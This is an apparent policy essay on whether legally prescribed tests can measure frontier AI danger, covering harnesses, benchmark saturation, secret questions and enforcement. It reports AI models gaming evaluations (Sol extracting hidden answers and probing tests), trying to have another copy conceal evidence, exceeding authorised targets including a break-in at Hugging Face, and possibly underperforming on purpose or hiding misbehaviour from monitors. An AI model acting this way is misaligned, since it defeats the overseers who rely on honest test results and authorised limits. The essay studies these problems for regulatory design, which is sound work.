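ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests how well a model learns without instructions. It does not measure danger, but it shows unusually clearly what a harness can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same OpenAI model. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

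Higher spending does not explain the difference, since Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, against $26,000 with the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness at any setting.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A law on dangerous capabilities would usually need the second kind of score, since an attacker will use whatever tools work best. But if each developer supplies its own harness, the regulator loses the equal treatment that makes a prescribed test attractive. The two kinds of score are also easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*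 says that TNW's earlier coverage had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, without noting that the harnesses differed.

The Sol results are a public example of weak elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every turn. OpenAI wrote that other testers had made similar mistakes before.

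A developer has good reason to check whether its settings are lowering the model's score on a puzzle benchmark, but much less reason to check on a test of whether the model can help make a weapon, because a low score there lets it release the model. A legal test would need to specify the memory settings and tools, or require testers to show that they had looked for better ones.

Scoring can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

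METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. This could understate what Sol can do, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the shortcuts as successes gives a figure beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Leaving those attempts out removes the data from several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

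If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, Sol would have passed or failed depending on a scoring rule. The legislature could choose that rule, but the measurement would be unsound whichever rule it chose. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is the kind of expert judgement that a prescribed test is supposed to make unnecessary.

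The result of even a simple refusal test depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model and scored them under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers as failures, another added any answer where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest added gibberish. Multiplying each failure rate by the expected number of queries gives three forecasts of the number of incidents. A company and its regulator could agree about what each answer contained but use different definitions, and so disagree about whether the model had passed.

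### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. To score low deliberately, a model would need to be able to recognise a test, among other things. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and METR did not claim that Sol had deliberately scored low.

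METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. METR partly attributed this openness to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

By this reasoning, METR could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could not tell from a better score whether the model had improved or had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

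OpenAI has since reported a large improvement of this sort. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in its public products, did so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

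Astra may really be much better at staying within its limits, and a fall from 48 per cent to zero is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. But the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases, and a model that passed all of 100 cases could still fail 3 per cent of the time. The developer also designed the test after a famous incident, so a capable model might recognise the situation.

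Adding more prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous and would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If such a model can recognise the assessor's prompts, it will pass whether there are 100 or 100 million of them, so a pass gives the assessor no reason to lower the 5 per cent estimate. Kaur argues that if one decision by the model controls all its answers, the answers together cannot provide more information than that decision does.

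### Whether safety belongs to the model

Some critics think testers would be asking the wrong question even if models never hid anything. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. A phishing email may look exactly like an ordinary work email that asks someone to open an attachment, because the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To make sure the model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

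They make the same argument about biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. On this view, asking whether a model can be misused is pointless because it always can. The main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and testers should concentrate on giving early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

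Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train their models to refuse to produce them. They also apply their argument less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings. He considers blanket statements that exclude either option unhelpful, and thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought.

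O'Keefe's position is easier to apply to biology. A model's ability to guide someone through difficult laboratory work is largely a property of the model, even though the harm also depends on the user's intentions, equipment and luck. There is also no safeguard comparable to an email scanner to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen. Models' abilities have also changed since the essay appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, and describes corresponding safeguards.

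Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about what passing a test can show. Certifying that a model is safe would mean covering every use, including harmful uses in which the model receives only innocent-looking requests. A tester can demonstrate the narrower claim that a model can do something dangerous.

### Triggers instead of clearance

A test can show that a model has an ability more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks one. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, and others can reproduce the result, they have shown that the model has the ability. If the testers fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used the wrong harness, asked the wrong questions or stopped too soon.

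A positive result can also be wrong, because instructions that look convincing may not work in a laboratory, but experts can check them. If a procedure wrongly flags one in a hundred incapable models, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by up to 100. When the danger is rare, a clean result from a short list of questions lowers those odds by a much smaller factor.

Lawmakers can use this difference. A test that gives *clearance* permits release when the model passes. A test that serves as a *trigger* imposes further duties when the model reaches a certain score. As first drafted, Protocol B gives clearance to any model that scores 40 per cent or less. A drafter could turn it into a trigger:

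"A developer whose model scores above 20 per cent on Protocol B shall test the model's safeguards against attack and give an independent assessor full access before release. A lower score does not relieve the developer of any other duty."

Mistakes in trigger tests and clearance tests also have different consequences. If a trigger test flags a harmless model, the developer pays for safeguards and an assessment that the model did not need. If a clearance test passes a dangerous model, the public faces the danger, and the developer can cite the government's own test in its defence.

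The distinction is mostly a matter of words if the law requires nothing else for models that fall below the trigger, because the trigger then clears them. The redrafted Protocol B is therefore an improvement only if its last sentence refers to real duties, such as monitoring use, reporting incidents and retesting after a change. The lower threshold also helps, because it leaves some margin for tests that don't bring out a model's full capabilities.

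Clearance is still reasonable for some narrow questions. A regulator could require a biology filter to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the attacks that an independent team draws from a defined collection. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent trials with no misses, which would be easy to run. The result would apply only to that collection, so the clearance should be limited to it.

Triggers work least well when a model underperforms on purpose. Such a model would score below 20 per cent however dangerous it was, so it would not set off the trigger. Testing could still reveal a dangerous ability in principle, but in practice the law would depend on the model performing as well as it can.

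One response is to use triggers that the model cannot influence by answering badly, such as the amount of computing power used in training. American and European laws already use it to decide which models to cover, although it is a crude measure of danger. A law could also require deeper testing when results are inconsistent, for example when a model solves advanced problems in molecular biology but fails elementary questions about dangerous viruses.

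Testers can also make underperformance harder. They can fine-tune the model on correct answers to similar questions, which may bring out an ability it was withholding, or examine its chain of thought and internal workings for signs that it recognised the test. These methods require access to more than the finished product, so if lawmakers want testers to use them, the law has to grant that access. None of them is certain to work, and fine-tuning can add new abilities as well as reveal existing ones.

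The law can also set what happens when a test is inconclusive. Under a rule that counts only proven dangers, METR's three figures for Sol would have no legal effect, because METR trusted none of them. A more cautious rule would treat the model as having reached the threshold until better evidence showed otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to prevent cheating, run enough trials and help testers with elicitation, since inconclusive results would cost them money. But the rule would be unfair to a developer if a flaw in the government's own test caused the inconclusive result, and a cautious agency could keep calling results inconclusive to block a model it disliked. A right of appeal would help with both problems.

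### When the test causes the harm

The Hugging Face break-in and the nineteen unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded all happened during evaluation. A law that controls only the release of a model would not prevent such harm, because it occurs before release, while the developer or assessor is carrying out the testing the law requires.

Better testing can increase this danger. Testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and let it work for hours to find out what it can do. They also make the surroundings look as real as possible to keep it from recognising the test, and live websites are more convincing than imitations. A regulator that demands thorough elicitation but not containment would therefore encourage risky experiments.

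A testing law should therefore set conditions for the test as well as for the model. It could require testers to isolate the model from outside systems they don't have permission to use, watch long runs as they happen, stop any run that goes beyond its authorised targets, and tell anyone affected. These rules are much easier to write than a pass mark for biological danger. An inspector can check whether a test computer had an open internet connection without knowing how dangerous the model was.

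## Whether a legal test can keep pace with models and resist gaming

A rule that testers must disconnect the test computer from the internet will make as much sense in five years as it does now. A pass mark on a set of questions becomes outdated sooner, because models improve and developers learn what the test contains. Officials would have to replace the questions before then, and existing standards schemes are far too slow for this.

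| Process | How long it took |
|---|---|
| A corrected set of research-level mathematics problems, from publication to a score of 98 per cent | Under 3 months |
| A coding test, from a best score of 23 per cent to one of 80 per cent | 8 months |
| A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, from the first session to the published result | Nearly 8 months |
| A new US cryptography standard, from the start of testing to the first certificates | 27 months |
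| European standards for high-risk AI, from the official request to the date when the rules they support apply | About 4½ years, if that date holds |
| The same US cryptography standard, from first public draft to approval | Nearly 12 years |

### The short life of a mathematics test

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 mathematics problems, in July 2025. The problems would take a specialist hours or even days to solve, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that the best model that month solved 6.3 per cent. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI announced a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

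It was also faulty for most of that time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes made on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems after a review. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The corrected version was less than three months old when OpenAI announced Astra's score.

Even the makers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, misjudged how long it would last. When the best score on its easier tiers was still 50 per cent, they expected it to saturate in "the next year or two", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Its hardest tier was saturated within months. A legislator who had relied on their estimate to set a review date would probably have chosen one that was too late.

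### When a third of the questions are broken

Coding tests have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test, was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its content had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which models add features to real software projects. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of the whole newer test that found 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks unsolvable.

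OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review backed by a researcher's judgement identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Some tasks rejected correct solutions for not using a name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

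In a legal test, these faults would push scores in opposite directions. Suppose Protocol B, the invented biology test with a pass mark of 40 per cent, wrongly rejects every correct answer on 30 per cent of its tasks. A model that could solve 55 per cent of all the tasks would score 0.7 × 55, or 38.5 per cent, and the developer could release it because the score is below the mark. If the faulty tasks accepted wrong answers instead, the test would block harmless models. An agency that found the mistake a year later would have to decide what to do about every model it had already cleared.

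### What saturation does to a pass mark

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and differ by no more than chance would explain. They examined 60 widely used tests of language models and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated.

However, a legal test can be useful without ranking the best models. Almost every new car passes its crash tests, and the tests still keep bad designs off the road. A test of whether a biology filter blocks known attacks could likewise remain useful after every major developer had passed it, though regulators would need to add newly discovered attacks.

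Saturation is harder to accept in a test of dangerous capability. Once every new frontier model scores 90 per cent on Protocol B, a law that blocks any model above 40 per cent would block them all. If the protocol measures the ability to help make a weapon, the legislature may have wanted that result. If it measures textbook biology, officials will face great pressure to raise the limit, and they will have no basis in the test results for deciding how far. Saturation does less harm if a high score on Protocol B only triggers further duties, because every frontier developer would have to test its safeguards and admit an assessor.

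In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that tests on fixed lists often become outdated faster than officials can update the lists. They consider a saturated test with known faults the worst case, because people may believe it has settled a question about what models can do.

Replacing old tests is also getting more expensive. The usual test was a text question with an easily graded answer that an expert could work out in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this format obsolete and suggests alternatives, including images, much longer tasks, work that only experienced people can judge, and problems that no human has solved. Some of the most informative AI tests now need a panel of judges, which would be awkward for a prescribed test because the court in the *Chrysler* case wanted instrument readings instead of human opinions.

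### A biology trial overtaken by new models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. The researchers put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory. They randomly chose 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some biology questions.

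Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had no protocols or instructors, and the people who judged their samples did not know who had used AI. Participants succeeded if they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded.

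This is not strong evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. Fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

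The trial is still better evidence than a question set for judging how much models help novices in the lab. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, yet they gave novices at most modest help with lab work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A pass mark based on written questions would have exaggerated what these novices could do.

But the result was already old when it was published. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived partway through, on 7 August, and participants got Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the result on 18 February 2026. Epoch AI already had scores for GPT-5.2 by 23 January, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model.

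A law requiring such a trial before every release would delay each model by many months, and the developer might have trained the next one by then. Regulators could instead commission a large trial every year or two to check whether quicker tests predict its results. The basic comparison between people with the model and people without it should remain valid even as each trial's results go out of date. A law could sensibly fix that design and a minimum number of participants, while allowing the tasks to be updated.

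### Waiting for Europe's standards

Article 9 of the AI Act, on high-risk systems, depends on technical standards that are not ready. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the Act's high-risk rules by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until late October 2025, when the one on quality management did.

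The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies faced complying without the standards for how to do so. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards among its reasons, and the Digital Omnibus moved the main date to December 2027.

The bodies are slow partly because they work by consensus. Committees of experts negotiate a draft, national standards organisations comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result. Companies get a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The process gives smaller countries, consumer groups and competitors a chance to object before a few large companies' methods become the official ones. This is reasonable for lifts, which change little in four years, but the period from the Commission's request to December 2027 is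 almost four times as long as the whole life of FrontierMath Tier 4.

### A patch without a certificate

After a standard is written, products still have to be tested against it. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must generally choose encryption hardware or software tested under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited private laboratory does the testing, and officials from NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

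NIST published a draft of the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2007 and approved it in 2019. Testing began in September 2020, and the first certificates followed in December 2022. Since then, vendors have commonly waited more than a year for the official review after the laboratory finishes its work.

A certificate covers a particular version of the module. If the vendor fixes a security hole, the repaired version has no certificate until the scheme has processed the change. Agencies may then have to choose between a certified module with a known hole and a safer, uncertified one. Steve Marquess, who managed validations for the widely used OpenSSL library, described one case in a blog post titled "Secure or Compliant, Pick One". A module derived from OpenSSL lost its certificate after its developers disclosed and fixed a flaw, while companies that had certified near-identical copies under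 other names kept theirs. The scheme now has a quicker route for fixing published vulnerabilities.

If the law let developers offer only the exact version of a model that passed the test, they would constantly have to delay safety fixes. Suppose a researcher finds a way around a model's biology filter on Monday and the developer has a fix by Wednesday. The fix would have to wait for a retest, and people could still bypass the filter until then. Exempting every update would be no better, because developers also use updates to make models more capable. The law could allow urgent safeguard fixes at once and require a retest within, say, 30 days, but it would need a stricter rule for changes that add abilities.

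### The car that recognised its test

A company that knows a test in detail can design its product to recognize the test. Laboratories measure a car's emissions by putting it on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Europe's old test lasted about 20 minutes and never changed. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that some Volkswagen diesels contained software, known as a defeat device, that could detect when a car was following such a test.

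According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect when a car was being tested. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down while its steering wheel hardly moves. Researchers who later took the code apart found that it compared the distance covered over time with stored profiles of the official tests. As long as a car stayed within one of these profiles, the software ran the pollution controls properly. On the road, the software turned them down, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

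The official test had missed the excess emissions for years. Researchers at West Virginia University came across them when they drove cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. California's regulators followed up in the laboratory by repeating one part of the standard test, and emissions rose as the run went on. The software was designed to recognize the standard test, and this slight change was enough to disrupt it.

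Europe had been working on a road test since 2011, because researchers already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The test became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. A car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic, and no two trips are the same. This makes the test much harder for software to recognise, but the readings are less precise. The EU therefore first allowed diesels to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and tightened the allowance later. The rules also limit the temperature, altitude and driving style during the trip, so a manufacturer could still neglect emissions outside those limits. Even so, roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones.

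An AI regulator could copy the road test by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts without warning. This would work for testing safeguards on a released product, but not for testing capabilities before release, when there are no customer requests for the regulator's to blend in with.

### Cheating that nobody planned

An AI developer can spoil a test by accident, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the defeat device. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which is likely to include public tests, their answers and discussions of both. A model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Some models also find answers during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models had copied solutions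 from the projects' change histories. A model with evaluation awareness might even recognise a test and change its behaviour, as the defeat device did, without anyone having programmed it to.

Memorising the answers to a test of dangerous capability would raise a model's score and make it look more dangerous. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train the model to fail or refuse the test's questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the published questions would improve the score, and the developer could truthfully call it safety training.

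American law sets emission limits and also bans defeat devices, and AI law could similarly ban developers from training models on the tests it prescribes. A breach would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's was, because a contaminated model contains no separate code that recognises the test. To help investigators, the law could require developers to search their training data for the test questions and keep the results, which would make the prescribed test depend partly on a process duty.

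### Secret questions and fair notice

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against gaming. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that started in July 2026, tests models in a closed environment on data their developers have not seen. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE has no pass mark, but a government agency could run a legally required test with secret questions in much the same way.

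A secret set of test tasks becomes less secret each time it is used. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 tasks and draws 500 at random for each test. After 14 tests, about half of the tasks will have appeared at least once, because 0.95¹⁴ is roughly 0.49. If seven developers each submitted two models a year, this would take one year. Developers could record every task they were given if the models ran on their own computers. The regulator could run the models on its own machines instead, but developers would be reluctant to hand over files worth billions of dollars.

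A regulator can also hold back some questions to detect leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. This is the opposite of what a leak would produce, and Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. With groups this small, even a gap of 30 percentage points could be due to chance, so the check would detect only a very large leak.

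Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, but they had only four private tests, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Saturation is also a different problem from leaking, since a model that has really improved will do well on secret questions too.

Prescribed tests are attractive because they give developers fair notice of what the law requires, and keeping the tests secret conflicts with that. A developer that fails a secret test cannot check whether the questions were sound, and the faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro suggest that many questions would be flawed. SWE-bench Pro has public tasks, so an outside auditor was able to find problems by the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Most of FrontierMath was private, so outsiders had to wait for Epoch AI's own review.

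Courts may also object to secret tests. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public had a right of access to certain harmonised standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law. A secret standard that decided whether a company could sell its AI model would be hard to reconcile with that ruling. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's use of secret models in its bank stress tests has already led to a lawsuit.

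A regulator could reduce the unfairness by publishing the topics, the scoring, the tools allowed, the pass mark and a few sample questions for developers to practise on, while keeping the current questions secret. It could also publish retired questions so that outsiders could look for mistakes. For questions about weapons, a small panel with security clearance would have to check them instead.

Mathematics tests can also prevent leaks by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a successor to Tier 4 made up of 68 such problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knows the answers, so they cannot leak, and software can check a proof. Biological weapons tests should not copy this, because a model that solved an open problem in making a pathogen more dangerous would have created the danger the test was meant to detect.

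### Expiry dates and faster updates

A law can give each test an expiry date. Cryptographic certificates already have one, normally five years after they are issued, but the mathematics tests suggest that a frontier AI test might need replacing every few months. The law must also say what happens if no replacement is ready. Developers gain from every delay if the duty lapses, and the expiry date has little effect if the old test continues. A better fallback would be to require an independent assessor's approval until officials adopted a new test, which would give developers a reason to help write one.

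Officials could also retire a test when it stops working. Akhtar and colleagues offer a possible measure, a saturation index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions the best model scores 97 per cent and the fifth-best 94. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if the test had only about 32 questions (the square root of 1,000), to stop very large tests from dominating their comparison. The standard error is then 5.2 percentage points, *R* is about 0.58 and the index is 0.72, so the test looks saturated. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error falls below 1 point and the index is almost zero. The square root is reasonable for research,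 but a company that wanted to keep an easy test in law could argue in court for using all 1,000 questions.

Legislatures can speed up the replacement of tests by delegating it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk, and add benchmarks for identifying models that pose it, without new legislation. The European Parliament and member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The objection period alone could outlast the corrected version of Tier 4. China's standard calls for monthly updates to question banks, but apparently leaves the questions to the companies being tested.

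Delegation works better if the law lets the delegate replace questions without a new legal act each time. Officials could consult the public once on a specification that sets out what the test measures, how hard it should be and how to check new questions. Testers could then write new questions to that specification every month. The pass mark would still need care, because 40 per cent on an easier set of questions is a lower standard. Examination boards deal with this by putting some old questions in each new paper and comparing how candidates do on them, but AI models may have seen the old questions in training.

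### Standards for reporting a test

Reporting rules should stay useful longer than test questions, because readers of any result will want to know how many attempts the model had and which tools it used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things that a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests so that third parties can judge whether the tests were rigorous. The list is divided into six categories and comes with examples of good reporting. Outsiders can also apply it to published reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does with three developers' reports from spring 2025.

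NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers voluntary guidance on choosing and running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 and acknowledged in the draft that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published its own best practices in July. They do not cover building tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards or tests of AI agents. These limits are reasonable for a first guide, but setting a pass mark for a dangerous model would require agreement on most of the omitted topics.

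A law could make a list like STREAM's compulsory now and update it every few years. New York's original replication clause had a similar purpose, though it would have required enough detail to repeat a test as well as judge it. Compulsory reporting would make weak tests easier to spot, particularly if developers also had to report faulty questions. For example, a score of 38.5 per cent on Protocol B would be much less reassuring if the developer also reported that 30 per cent of the test's tasks rejected correct answers. But a developer could still describe its tests perfectly and then release a dangerous model.

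## Whether a testing duty can be enforced

Suppose a regulator finds that a developer tested its model for biological danger with 50 easy questions, giving the model one attempt at each and no tools. The regulator's options depend on how precisely the law told the developer to test. An American appeals court has refused to enforce an order that, in effect, told a company to do a reasonable job.

### The laboratory that shared its files

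The billing manager at LabMD, an American cancer-testing laboratory, had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy, and had set it to share her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder held a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people, which anyone on the file-sharing network could download.

In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, issued a complaint alleging that LabMD's security was deficient as a whole, though it could have limited the complaint to LimeWire. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a comprehensive programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

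The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the Commission's order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was an unfair practice, but they found that the order held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Breaking such an order could cost a company up to $41,484 a day, so the company had to be able to tell what the order required.

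The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Nothing in the order shows who is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for holding someone in contempt of court. If the court ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the court would be running LabMD's business on the FTC's instructions.

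Experts might disagree about whether an AI developer should fine-tune the model before the biology test. One would call this essential, while another would call it unrealistic because few terrorists could fine-tune a model. An order to "test reasonably" would probably fail in the same way.

The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and the judges did not hold that a duty of reasonable care is unenforceable. Courts routinely apply that duty in negligence cases. A court could still find that testing a model with 50 easy questions was careless and penalise the developer under a law that required reasonable testing. It would have difficulty only if it ordered the developer to fix the testing, because the order would have to name the missing steps. The judges indicated that a narrow order against LabMD, such as one to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs, would have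 been enforceable.

The case also took five years, from the FTC's complaint to its defeat, and LabMD had stopped operating by then. A frontier developer would have replaced the disputed model many times in that period.

### What the FTC changed

The FTC rewrote its data-security orders the next year. Seven orders from 2019 still required a comprehensive programme but added specific safeguards against the failings in each complaint, according to a blog post by the FTC's head of consumer protection. Alston & Bird's *FTC Blog Post Highlights Efforts to Strengthen Data Security Orders* (2020) lists the safeguards by company. Equifax, a credit bureau that had left a known security hole open before a large breach in 2017, had to run a system for installing software fixes. InfoTrax, which served multilevel marketing companies, had to monitor its systems for security incidents.

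The new orders also made the outside assessors more accountable. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own samples and interviews, and could no longer use certain legal privileges to keep their working papers from the FTC. The FTC had the chance every two years to reject a company's assessor. A senior officer had to certify each year that the company was complying, which gave that officer a personal reason to check.

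An order against a careless AI developer could follow this pattern. It might require the developer to make ten attempts at each task, test the model with the tools that customers get, test a fine-tuned version, and have an assessor read a random sample of the transcripts. A court could enforce these requirements. But the LabMD order would have lasted until at least 2036, and a list of AI testing methods would be out of date long before then. An order for AI would need a way to revise the list, with notice and a hearing for the developer each time.

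The kinds of duty leave a regulator with quite different things to prove about the developer with 50 easy questions.

| Duty | What the regulator has to prove | What the developer can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | The developer did not run Protocol B, or ran it wrongly | Facts, such as which harness it used |
| Outcome duty | The model gives material help with a weapon | Nearly everything, with rival experts |
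| Duty to test reasonably | A careful developer would have tested better | Which expert is right about good practice |
| Duty to follow its own framework | The framework promised a better test | What the framework means |
| Appointed assessor | The developer released the model without approval | Whether the assessor acted fairly |

### Holding developers to their own words

California's SB 53 avoids much of the LabMD problem by having developers write the specific requirements they must follow. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the duty to "write, implement, comply with" a framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

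The law's ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's statements about following its framework. The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

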